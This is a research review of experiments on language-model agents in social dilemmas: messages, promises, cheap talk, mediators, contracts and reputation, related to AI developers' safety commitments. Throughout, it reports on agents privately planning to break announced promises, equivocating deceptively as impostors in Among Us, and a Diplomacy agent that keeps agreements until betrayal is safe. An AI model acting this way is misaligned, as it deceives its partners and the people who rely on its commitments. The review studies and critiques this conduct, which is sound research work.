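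A cleaner control would deliver a real message from another game. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) uses this kind of swap to study models that pass internal states to each other instead of text. The substitute has the same sender and structure but concerns a different problem. In one setting, the study found a substantial effect from content and a comparable effect unrelated to content. The tasks weren't social dilemmas, but the same swap would work in the security dilemma if agents could read a message before their first choice.

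### Steadier play can still be defection

An earlier paper, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026), found that messages can make cooperation less erratic from round to round. It used ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with the same four models as the irrelevant-text test and six descriptions of the situation, such as a business rivalry or a friendship. For each combination of model and description, the study fitted a smooth curve to the average cooperation rates in the ten rounds and measured how far the averages strayed from it. Messages significantly reduced these deviations in 17 of the 24 combinations.

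A population would get a perfect score on this measure by always defecting or by always cooperating. Lore and Heydari value predictability whichever outcome it produces, because a system that behaves consistently is easier to correct. Predictability is a reasonable aim for a designer, but it is not evidence that messages help agents keep a safety commitment. The measure can also miss inconsistent agents. If half the agents alternate between cooperating and defecting, and the other half do the same in the opposite rounds, the average level of cooperation stays constant.

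The gains were largest for the models that were most erratic without messages. Lore and Heydari also ran the games at temperature zero. Without messages, Granite still fluctuated sharply in all six situations and Qwen in five, so random sampling wasn't the cause. Messages removed most or all of the fluctuation. But in the friendship version, messages disrupted Falcon and Gemma, which had been perfectly steady without them.

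Very short messages could also do harm in larger groups. In networks of 50 agents, where each agent sent one message to all its neighbours, full sentences either helped or made no significant difference. Limiting messages to one word made play significantly less steady for Qwen in one type of network and for Gemma in two. The changes were small, at most about 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale. Still, the success of "stag" in a group of four may not carry over to a large network, especially in a game without an obvious word to agree on.

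None of this explains the fall in wars, because steadiness is about changes from one round to the next, and a single choice nearly always decided the security dilemma.

### People talking to a chatbot

People playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2 could read its messages before making their first choice. After one chat, their cooperation rose from 49% to 84% of rounds. The increase appeared in the first round of each game, when 58% of people cooperated without a chat and about 92% cooperated after one.

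The chatbot opened with cooperation in 98% to 100% of games even without a chat, so the change came from the people. Without a chat, many of them defected against a partner that was ready to cooperate. Anwar and Georgalos found a recognisable rule for the whole game in 98% of the chatbot's statements before play, compared with 21% of people's. About half of the chatbot's statements set out tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. This content probably mattered, although no treatment gave people a chat without useful information.

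The comparison has a weakness because the games with a chatbot and a chat were played in Lancaster and those without a chat in Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos used the same software and instructions in both places and recruited similar students, so location probably accounts for little of the 35-point difference.

When people could chat before every round, they cooperated at least as often with the chatbot (85% of rounds) as with another person (76%). The difference was borderline significant, and it shrank to 3 percentage points in the last three games.

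People may have followed different strategies with human and chatbot partners. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% played tit-for-tat against a human and nobody did against the chatbot, where the most common strategy was unconditional cooperation. These estimates are rough because the two strategies produce the same behavior until somebody defects, and only about 16% of rounds in the chatbot games with chat came after a defection.

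The finding that people kept their promises but carried out only half their threats mostly describes the chatbot, GPT-5.2, as Anwar and Georgalos's breakdown by speaker shows. When people could chat before every round, they made only about 14 of the 558 threats of punishment and about 10 of the 520 conditional promises to cooperate. The 50% figure covers 108 threats made just after the partner defected, so the chatbot made at least 94 of those. Conditional promises were kept in 98% of the cases where the condition was met or the game was just starting, and that figure also mainly reflects the chatbot's behavior.

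The evidence on people's own promises is weaker. In games between two humans, players cooperated after 85% of statements that contained a commitment and 78% of those that didn't.

The chatbot's unfulfilled threats may not all have been bluffs. If its partner defects, the chatbot might say that it will cooperate for now but defect if this happens again. The study would count this as a threat not carried out, even if the chatbot did what it said. With a chat before every round, the chatbot could warn its partner when it would otherwise have had to retaliate, which may be one of the more useful things a channel provides after an agreement is broken.

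## Promises that agents can break in private

The chatbot's unfulfilled threats were hard to judge because nobody knew what it had intended when it made them. Broken promises raise the same problem, because an agent that announces one action and takes another may have planned to mislead its partners or may have changed its mind after hearing from them. Two linked experiments studied language models that could break promises in private, but only the second recorded what the models planned beforehand.

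### Every possible announcement in six games

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games for three to five players, each played once. They told each model to maximise its own payout. The model read the rules, its own public announcement and the other players' announcements, and then privately chose an action. There were no real other players, and the researchers assigned the model's announcement rather than letting it write one, so that every model faced the same situations.

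One of the games is the diner's dilemma, in which three diners agree to split the bill equally. An expensive dish gives $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, while a cheap one gives $5 and costs $2. A diner who switches from cheap to expensive gets $5 more enjoyment and adds $6 to the bill, but pays only $2 of that. The diner therefore gains $3 while the other two lose $2 each, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma with three players.

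There are six situations, because the model had announced either the cheap or the expensive dish, and none, one or both of the others had announced expensive. Shi and colleagues ran each situation five times and took the most common answer as the model's decision. They call it a selfish lie if the model announced cheap but ordered expensive, since it gained at the group's expense. They call it an altruistic lie if the model announced expensive but ordered cheap, since it lost $3 and helped the others.

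Other games allow two more types of lie. In a one-shot fishing game, three agents can each catch up to 5 fish, but if they catch more than 9 in total, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. Suppose one agent has announced 2 and the others 4 each, for a total of 10. If the first agent catches 1 instead, the lake survives and that agent gets a fish. This is a win-win lie, because the agent gains and the group does not lose. A lie is called sabotaging when neither the agent nor the group gains.

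The table shows how often each model broke its announcement in the three-player games, averaged over all six games.

| | All broken | Win-win | Selfish | Altruistic | Sabotaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 40% | 22% | 1% | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 41% | 22% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 39% | 22% | 1% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62% | 24% | 11% | 9% | 18% |
| Qwen3 235B | 56% | 21% | 22% | 4% | 9% |
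| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 25% | 13% | 1% | 16% |
| GPT-5-nano | 54% | 35% | 17% | 1% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52% | 26% | 6% | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen3 30B | 33% | 13% | 3% | 4% | 13% |

Across all group sizes the average was 56.6%, and the size of the group made almost no difference.

### What an agent that ignored its promise would score

The average of 56.6% is lower than the 66.7% that an agent would score if it ignored its announcements. Three of the games offer two actions and three offer six, and the researchers assigned every possible announcement equally often. Such an agent, even if it chose at random, would match its announcement half the time in the two-action games and one time in six in the six-action games. It would therefore "lie" in 50% and 83% of situations, or 66.7% on average. GPT-5-mini scored exactly 66.7% at every group size.

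The figure is therefore weak evidence about the models' willingness to deceive. It suggests that an assigned announcement had no influence on what GPT-5-mini did and little influence on what most of the others did. Only the smaller Qwen model usually did what it had announced.

In the diner's dilemma, the overall rate of broken promises is a poor guide to whether those broken promises were selfish. With three diners, GPT-5 and DeepSeek each broke half of their announcements, but all of GPT-5's broken promises were selfish and all of DeepSeek's were altruistic. This would happen if GPT-5 always ordered the expensive meal and DeepSeek always ordered the cheap one. But DeepSeek's generosity may not be a stable trait, since with five diners it broke 80% of its announcements, and most of those lies were selfish.

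Sorting the lies by type is more informative, but it depends on the assumption that everyone else does what they announced. In the volunteer's dilemma, an agent that volunteers gets nothing, and each agent that doesn't gets $1 as long as somebody else does. If nobody volunteers, everyone loses $5. Suppose three agents announce that they will volunteer. One of them can back out and earn $1 without causing the $5 loss, so its broken promise counts as a win-win lie. But if all three reason this way, each loses $5.

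The same assumption may explain some apparent sabotage. In the El Farol game, agents choose whether to go to a bar that is fun only when fewer than half of them go. With three agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it announced in every situation. In half of those situations, it would have lost money if the others had kept their word, but it may have expected them to switch as well.

### Did the models know they were breaking a promise?

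Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. A score of 1 meant the reasoning never mentioned the announcement, 3 meant it acknowledged the change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering", and 5 meant it discussed strategy. They conclude that most of the models usually broke promises without expressing any awareness of it.

Their own figures support this for only four of the nine models, if scores of 1 and 2 count as a lack of awareness. Such scores made up 89% of the total for GPT-5-nano and 85% for GPT-5-mini, but 47% for GPT-5, 29% for Claude and 21% for the larger Qwen model. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model could have noticed the conflict without mentioning it.

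The high scores are no easier to interpret. In one top-scoring example, Claude explained that it had "announced 0 to encourage others to catch more" fish. But the researchers had chosen that announcement, so Claude was making up a motive for it.

This experiment measures whether a model keeps a commitment attributed to it. It can't measure deception in the sense of sending a message to create a false belief, because the models sent no messages. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned commitment would probably break its own too. That is plausible but far from certain, since people feel more bound by promises they chose to make.

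### Plans, announcements and actions over ten rounds

In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan. The agents then made public announcements one after another, and after hearing them all, each privately chose an action. Afterwards they saw everyone's actions and rated how much they trusted each of the others. Those ratings went into the next round's planning prompt.

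The private plan helps to separate lying from a change of mind. If an agent plans to order expensive, announces cheap and then orders expensive, it planned the lie. If it plans to order cheap, announces cheap and then orders expensive, Shi and colleagues call the break impulsive. That agent might have had a good reason to reconsider, because it had just heard the other announcements.

Eighteen conditions used five copies of one model. The table shows the share of announcements that agents in these groups broke and, in brackets, the share of those breaks that were planned. In the weakest link game, agents choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own effort.

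| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diner's dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| Public goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Fishing | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| El Farol bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Weakest link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Overall, when agents broke an announcement, they had planned to do so about four times in five. Impulsive breaks were common mainly in the fishing, bar and volunteering games. In these games the best action depends on what the others will do, so we would expect honest agents to change their minds too.

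As Shi and colleagues acknowledge, the model wrote the plans on request, so they are not a perfect record of intent. The planning prompt also included separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say in public, which suggests that the two could differ. A prompt about only the intended action might have produced fewer planned lies.

A planned lie doesn't have to be exploitative either. In the diner's dilemma, the Llama agents usually said they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They cooperated nearly all the time and earned 2.99 a round, close to the 3 they would earn if all five always ordered the cheap meal. The GPT-5.2 agents broke their word about as often, but they promised to order the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one. They never cooperated and earned 2.00 a round.

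In the bar game, nearly all the Llama agents said they would go and then stayed home, perhaps to keep the others away. They earned almost nothing. If two of the five had gone, those two would have earned 10 each without reducing the others' earnings.

In the volunteer's dilemma, the supposedly win-win lie hurt everyone. Groups of Claude agents and groups of Llama agents both averaged exactly −5 in the first round, which means nobody volunteered in any game, even though 60% of the Claude agents and 98% of the Llama agents had announced that they would.

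### Honesty without cooperation

Some agents kept lying throughout. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% of its announcements in every round of the diner's dilemma, and Llama broke at least 83% in every round of the public goods game. Other agents soon became more honest. In the diner's dilemma, Claude broke 100% of its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. Only GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma clearly became less honest, with its share of broken announcements rising from 10% to about 33%.

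More honest agents were not always more cooperative. Claude's payoff in the diner's dilemma stayed at about 2.00, so its agents were still ordering the expensive meal, though they mostly no longer denied it.

In the public goods game, Claude and GPT-5.2 both became more honest, but only Claude's agents began to contribute much more. Each agent has 5 tokens, and the group splits a pot worth 1.5 times what its members put in. If the average contribution is c, the average payoff is 5 − c + 1.5c, or 5 + c/2. Both models broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and fewer than 10% in the last. Claude's average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07 between those rounds, so its agents went from contributing nothing to contributing about 2.1 tokens each. GPT-5.2's average payoff was only 5.03 in the last round, so its agents were contributing almost nothing and were usually honest about it.

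In the weakest link game, Claude agents kept all 1,000 of their announcements and earned the maximum of 5 in every round. This fits the theory of cheap talk well. No agent can gain by dropping its effort below that of the others, so a promise of high effort is self-committing, as in a stag hunt. But GPT-5.2 earned only 0.62 with the same channel and payoffs, so a favourable game isn't enough for every model to do well.

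Both experiments show how models treat their own and other agents' promises. Neither included groups that couldn't make announcements, so the results don't show whether making promises raised cooperation.

### Who loses in mixed groups

The other 108 conditions mixed one or two agents of one model with three or four of another. The most obvious losers were Llama agents in the diner's dilemma.

The payoffs show what the agents ordered. Everyone pays the same share of the bill, so in any round an expensive order earns exactly 5 more than a cheap one. The gap between two models' average payoffs therefore shows how much more often one of them ordered expensive. The group's total payoff is 10 plus 1 for each cheap order, so subtracting 10 gives the number of cheap orders. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation.

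| Group | Llama earns | Others earn | Llama orders cheap | Others order cheap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Llama, announcing first, and 4 GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 | 31% | 0% |
| 1 Llama, announcing last, and 4 GPT | 0.23 | 2.68 | 58% | 9% |
| 1 Llama, announcing first, and 4 Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 | 52% | 0% |
| 1 Llama, announcing last, and 4 Claude | −0.10 | 2.67 | 56% | 1% |
| 4 Llama and 1 GPT, announcing first | 2.60 | 4.15 | 97% | 66% |
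| 4 Llama and 1 GPT, announcing last | 1.82 | 6.31 | 90% | 0% |
| 2 Llama and 3 GPT | 4.38 | 1.53 | 33% | 90% |

A lone Llama agent could have earned at least 2 by always ordering expensive. Shi and colleagues report that it was at a disadvantage from the first round through the tenth. They think Llama treated announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treated them as cheap talk. If so, Llama would order cheap because the others had promised to, and then pay for their expensive meals. Economists call this kind of misplaced trust credulity. Lore and Heydari use the term for receivers who give a biased message too much weight even though they know the sender's incentives.

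The details don't fit this explanation very well. When a lone Llama agent announced first, its GPT partners broke 79% of their announcements, but its Claude partners broke only 14%. Since the Claude agents almost always ordered expensive, they must have announced it about 86% of the time. Llama still ordered cheap in about half of the rounds with Claude, compared with less than a third with GPT, so it lost more to the partners that usually announced their orders truthfully. False promises may have misled it in the first round, but they can't explain most of its losses to Claude. Llama seems to favour ordering cheap, which works among its own copies but leads to losses with other models.

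A model could do much better with two agents in the group than with one. With two Llama agents among three GPT agents, the gap reversed, and the payoffs imply that GPT ordered the cheap option 90% of the time. The reversal might be real, since a lone GPT agent that announced first also cooperated fairly often. But some of the two-agent results look as if the model labels were swapped. In the bar game, one GPT agent broke 44% of its announcements and its Llama partners broke 98%. With two GPT agents, the reported rates are 93% for GPT and 43% for Llama. It would be worth checking the data before relying on the reversal.

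A large gap also doesn't necessarily mean exploitation. Shi and colleagues describe the gaps in the bar game as minimal, but their detailed results include some of the largest in the study. A lone Claude agent that announced first went to the empty bar and earned 7.40 a round, while the four Llama agents in its group stayed at home and earned 0.04 each. The Llama agents lost nothing by this, because they also stayed at home and earned about zero in their own groups.

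When Shi and colleagues mixed Claude with GPT in the diner's dilemma, both models ordered the expensive meal throughout and earned the same payoff, 2.00. In the first round, about 90% of their announcements were false, but by the fourth both were truthfully announcing that they would order the expensive meal. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, although neither had cooperated.

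This matters for safety commitments between rival developers, because a record of accurate statements can lead others to trust what a developer says without making that developer more cautious. A developer that is careful regardless of what the others announce could lose even to rivals that openly say they are racing ahead.

### Reports of private facts

A safety commitment may also depend on facts that only one side knows, such as how dangerous a developer's new model is. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn when the speaker has a reason to exaggerate.

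The standard example uses a number x that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the sender knows x. The receiver chooses an action and wants it to be as close to x as possible, while the sender wants it to be close to x + b. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen action and its own ideal. The bias b measures how far their interests diverge.

Suppose b is 0.1. The receiver can't rely on exact reports, because if it believed them, the sender would add 0.1. But a vaguer report can be honest. The sender could say "low" when x is below some cut-off t and "high" otherwise. The receiver's best response is then the middle of the reported range, which is t/2 after "low" and (1 + t)/2 after "high".

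For this to be stable, a sender whose number is exactly t must be indifferent between the two messages. Its ideal action, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the receiver's two responses:

t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, so t = 1/2 − 2b.

At a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. The receiver chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high", and a sender at the cut-off wants 0.4, halfway between the two. The receiver's average squared error falls from 0.083 without information to 0.031 with the message. The sender's average loss falls by the same amount, so both sides gain from the vague message.

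A third informative message isn't possible at this bias. The same indifference condition makes each range 4b longer than the one below it, or 0.4 longer here. If the lowest range has length L, the three lengths add up to 3L + 1.2, which is more than the total length of 1. With two messages, the cut-off reaches zero when b is 0.25. At that bias or above, no message can be informative because the sender would say "high" whatever it knew.

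In *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues ran this game with eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models revealed far more than the theory predicts. At a bias of 0.12, where at most two messages can be informative, reports from seven of the models carried about 82% of the available information, compared with 18% in the most informative equilibrium. The researchers excluded the eighth model, Llama 3.3, because too many of its answers were in the wrong format.

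The models mostly reported x plus their bias. A receiver that knows this can subtract the bias and recover x, so the exaggeration gains the sender nothing. A receiver that takes the report at face value takes the action that is best for the sender. Hasani Balyani and colleagues used a simulated receiver that had learned from many earlier messages how reports relate to the truth, an advantage a first-time receiver wouldn't have. Whether the added bias is deceptive again depends on the sender's intent, because a sender that expects the receiver to correct for it isn't trying to create a false belief.

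Telling the models to maximise their payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference. But when the prompt revealed how many ranges the equilibrium has, the newer reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages. So they can be strategically vague but rarely are unless prompted.

### Evasion in Among Us

Some theories of communication assume that agents can withhold information but not lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this approach with Crawford and Sobel's. In ordinary conversation, agents can withhold information, lie or give noncommittal answers.

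In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) looked for all of these in 1,100 games of Among Us, with Llama 3.2 playing every role. Most players are crewmates, who win by finishing their tasks or voting out all the impostors. The impostors secretly kill crewmates and win once they equal the remaining crewmates in number. When a player finds a body or calls a meeting, the survivors talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject.

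Google's Gemini labelled 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, meaning vague language that misleads without being strictly false. For example, an impostor might say it was near a room but didn't really see what happened. Gemini labelled another 2.2% as outright falsehoods and 0.7% as concealing a relevant fact. It couldn't classify the rest.

Evasion did little to help the impostors win. None of the types of deception predicted who won, and the estimated effect of equivocation was zero. Impostors won most games anyway, probably because their task was easier.

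Agents equivocated more often in games with more ejections (correlation about 0.56), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to growing suspicion. But more ejections also mean more meetings and more talk, so the number of equivocations would rise even if the agents were no more evasive.

The 91% figure may also include many statements that were vague but not deceptive. The published categories have no label for an honest statement, and equivocation was the most common type for crewmates as well as impostors. A crewmate who saw nothing has little definite to say. Gemini agreed with human coders 86% of the time in a check of 50 statements, but this agreement doesn't resolve the problem if the human coders had to choose from the same categories.

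Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages outright falsehoods more than vague answers. That can't be the full explanation, because GPT-5.2 announced a cheap meal and ordered an expensive one in round after round. Both the models and the channels differed. In the diner's dilemma, every announcement had to name a dish, so agents couldn't be vague, whereas an impostor could say almost anything. Developers who can word their own safety commitments have the same freedom as the impostor, and can make promises so vague that they are hard to break.

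## Contracts, mediators and reputation compared

An agent loses nothing by breaking a promise unless something besides the promise penalizes it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms that might do so: repetition, in which agents face the same partner again; reputation, in which strangers can learn what an agent did; mediation, in which agents can let a third party act for them; and contracting, in which agents can sign a contract that somebody enforces.

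The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, a small Qwen model and the older GPT-4o. Each agent was told to maximise its own points. The agents played four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the seller with the lower price profits at the other's expense. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner who may keep the proceeds.

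The prisoner's dilemma had these payoffs, with the agent's own payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating costs an agent 1 point and gives the other 2, so welfare and cooperation rise together, as in Susan and Roberto's dilemma.

When agents played once with no mechanism, the recent models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though less often in the public goods game. Across all six models, the cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma was about 10%, and GPT-4o accounted for about 8 percentage points of that.

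### How each mechanism works

Under repetition, the same agents keep playing. They see what everyone did in the last three rounds, and they are told in the prompt that there is an 80% chance of another round. Cooperation can be an equilibrium because that chance is above the threshold for these payoffs, which is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 50%, by the same calculation as for Susan and Roberto.

Under reputation, each agent gets a new random partner every round and sees that partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows the records of the partner's previous partners, and of those agents' previous partners.

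A mediator is a program that chooses an action for any agent that delegates to it. Each agent first proposes a rule for what the mediator should do, depending on how many agents delegate. The agents then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the one with the most votes wins. Finally, each agent either delegates or acts for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both agents delegate and defects if only one does. An agent then earns:

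| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating never earns less than acting alone, and it earns more if the other agent delegates too. This holds only if the mediator does not cooperate on behalf of a lone delegator. If it did, an agent could earn 3 by defecting against a delegator but only 2 by also delegating. One mediator printed among the study's prompts has this flaw.

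A contract attaches a payment to each action. Agents propose contracts and vote on them, and the winning contract takes effect only if everyone signs. Suppose an agent who cooperates collects 2 points from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. If only one cooperates, its payoff rises from 0 to 2 and the defector's falls from 3 to 1.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
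| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other agent does. For any payment t, an agent facing a cooperator earns 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting, while an agent facing a defector earns t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore the better choice in both cases when the payment is above 1.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation in equilibrium if repeated games are likely enough to continue. But there is also an equilibrium in which everyone defects and refuses to sign anything, so the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium language models will reach.

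### Scores by mechanism

The averages in the last column come directly from the study. The scores for single games are calculated from its average payoffs. A score of 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects, and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
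| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Nearly all of the contracts' lead over mediators comes from the public goods game. In that game, if only two of the three agents contribute, those two earn the same as if nobody had contributed, so a sensible mediator contributes only when all three delegate. If each agent delegates with probability 0.8, all three do so 51% of the time. A contract also needs all three agents to sign, but agents accepted the winning contract fairly reliably, whereas GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

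The payments in a contract can leave one party worse off even when the group does well. With contracts, agents in the public goods game earned 1.44 on average, out of a possible 1.5. But Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned if nobody had contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude's figure has a large margin of error (0.62) because each match-up ran only three times.

Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt as a check, and the ranking was almost reversed. The average payoff was 3.67 out of 5 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediators, 4.79 with repetition and about 4.9 with either kind of reputation. Agents in a stag hunt mainly need reassurance that others will cooperate, which a record of past cooperation can provide. Contracts may have complicated the game unnecessarily for the weaker models, since GPT-4o and Qwen earned only about 3.5 with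 them. If rival AI developers are in a stag hunt, a public record of caution could therefore support their safety commitments better than an elaborate contract.

### When partners change

In the prisoner's dilemma, the score falls from 0.77 with a fixed partner to 0.41 when partners change and each agent sees only its partner's record. The victim of a defection can retaliate against a fixed partner in the next round, but has to rely on strangers to retaliate when partners change.

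Strangers may also punish the wrong agent. Suppose Susan defects against a known cheat. Her next partner sees only that she defected and so defects against her, which damages that partner's record in turn. One solution is a rule under which an agent loses its good standing only by defecting against someone in good standing. Agents need the fuller record to apply this rule, because they have to know whom Susan was facing.

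Yet agents with the fuller record cooperated less. They may have struggled with the amount of history, which the prompt presents as a nested tree of matches. Cutting the history from three rounds to two raised the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma from 1.36 to 1.54. A more basic problem is that under reputation, models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, which left agents little reason to build a good record.

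With a fixed partner, changing the chance of another round to 70% or 90% made little difference to cooperation. This doesn't show that the models ignore the future, because the original value and both alternatives are above the 50% threshold. A test at 30% would be more informative. With changing partners, cooperation tended to be higher when another round was less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts.

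### Selection for payoff

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned most. All six models began with equal shares of the population. Over 1,000 steps, a model's share grew if it earned more than the others against the current mix, and shrank if it earned less.

Without a mechanism, selection lowered the average score from 0.07 to 0.02, because GPT-4o cooperated, lost points to the others and died out. Selection raised scores to 0.99 with repetition and to about 1.00 with mediators and contracts. Models that failed to delegate or defected too often became less common, and the remaining ones cooperated with each other. The simulation couldn't include reputation, because results under reputation don't break down into separate match-ups.

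This is encouraging, but no model learned anything during the simulation. The simulation only changed how much weight each recorded match-up received, so it can't show what would happen if a developer trained a new model to exploit these mechanisms. Diversity also disappeared in some cases. In the repeated traveler's dilemma, the survivors appear to have been mostly copies of Gemini with reasoning, and similar models may find it easier to cooperate.

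### Agreements without an enforcer

The contracts in *CoopEval* always pay out as written. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) earlier studied what happens when nobody enforces an agreement. It used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and benefit from coordinating their moves. The agents were not language models but neural networks trained on human games and then by reinforcement learning. They negotiated through two fixed protocols, one that let a pair agree not to attack each other on the next turn and another that let them agree on their exact moves.

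At first the agreements were binding. Negotiating agents won up to 56% more often than silent ones with the peace agreements, and up to 2.49 times as often when they agreed on exact moves. This competitive advantage need not mean higher welfare. It grew with the number of negotiators, so the ratio of 2.49 probably comes from games with six negotiators and one silent agent. In that case, the ratio is large mostly because the silent agent does so badly. If every game has one winner, the silent agent would win about 6% of games and each negotiator about 16%, compared with 14% for seven equal players.

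Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their agreements. The more sophisticated type assumed its partner would keep the agreement and chose its own best move accordingly. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

Two defences reduced the gain from cheating. Some agents refused all further agreements with a deviator. Others, called sanctioning agents, began choosing moves that would both raise their own chance of winning and lower the deviator's. When most players were sanctioning agents, deviators won less often than the sanctioning agents did.

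Kramár and colleagues also tuned a deviator to play against six sanctioning agents. It waited to break an agreement until it had a lot to gain and the others had little power to retaliate. It kept 99.8% of its peace agreements and won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents. When the agreements were on exact moves, it kept 99.7% of them and won only 1.0% more often.

These rates make the deviator look safer than it was. It typically first broke a peace agreement around turn 82 of about 101, and it won 53% of the games in which it broke one. Part of that success must come from its choosing to do so in games where it was already strong. Even so, a nearly perfect record is weak evidence that an agent will keep its word when the stakes are highest. An AI developer could likewise keep every safety commitment until its lead was too large for rivals to retaliate.

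Imposing sanctions also hurts the agents that do it, so each has a reason to leave it to others. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was only nearly stable. Bachrach and Kramár (2022) suggest in *AI for the board game Diplomacy* that agents may also need to meet over several games or have reputations to protect.

### What this implies for plain talk

Tewolde and colleagues don't count cheap talk as a mechanism because, like Susan's promise to Roberto, it leaves defection as the best choice. They also didn't test it. The score of 0.07 comes from agents that couldn't exchange messages, so it doesn't measure how well talk works.

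The gains that Lorè and colleagues found from messages don't show what messages do in a one-shot dilemma either, because their agents played repeated games without knowing the number of rounds. Messages were therefore added to repeated play, one of the four mechanisms, and they raised earnings by 0.4 to 1.0 points per agent per round, depending on the game.

The mediator and contract conditions also involve some communication, because agents read each other's proposals and vote on them. In a useful control, agents would propose, approve and sign a contract, then learn that nobody will enforce it. The drop in cooperation would show how much of the 0.80 depends on enforcement.

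Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, added mechanisms to a setting where agents could always talk. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one good, needed two others, and bartered with their neighbours for 200 rounds. An agent could cheat by accepting a trade and taking the goods without delivering its own. After round 50, Ng and Shen gradually added 16 programs that always cheated. The table shows the honest agents' average earnings.

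| | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1556 |
| Agents can drop partners | 339 | 336 | 1352 |
| Regulator with fines | 318 | 319 | 1288 |
| Talk only | 318 | 283 | 1209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1105 |
| Complaints to a court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

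Mediators again did well, and their advantage over talk grew from 13% to 44% as the cheats arrived. Contracts, the best mechanism in *CoopEval*, did slightly worse than talk. Agents had to negotiate a separate contract for each exchange, and they rejected many or let them expire. They also broke 21% of the contracts that came due, even though the penalty was twice the value of a traded unit. Contracts were already behind talk before any cheats arrived, so the planted cheats can't be the main reason for the poor result.

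The number of trades is a poor guide to welfare. Ng and Shen point to the low number of trades with contracts, 2,717 compared with 12,563 with talk only, but agents with a mediator also made fewer trades (8,330) than agents with talk only, and they earned more.

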